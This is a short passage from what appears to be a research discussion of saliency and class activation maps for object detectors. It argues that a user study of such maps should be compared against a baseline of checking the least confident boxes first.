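The study also points out that, in networks that end in global average pooling, a class activation map is a rearrangement of the class score, so it isn't independent evidence about that score. Most detector maps are not exact rearrangements, so this result may not apply to them. Even so, a study of whether saliency maps help people find false detections should compare using the maps with checking the least confident boxes first.
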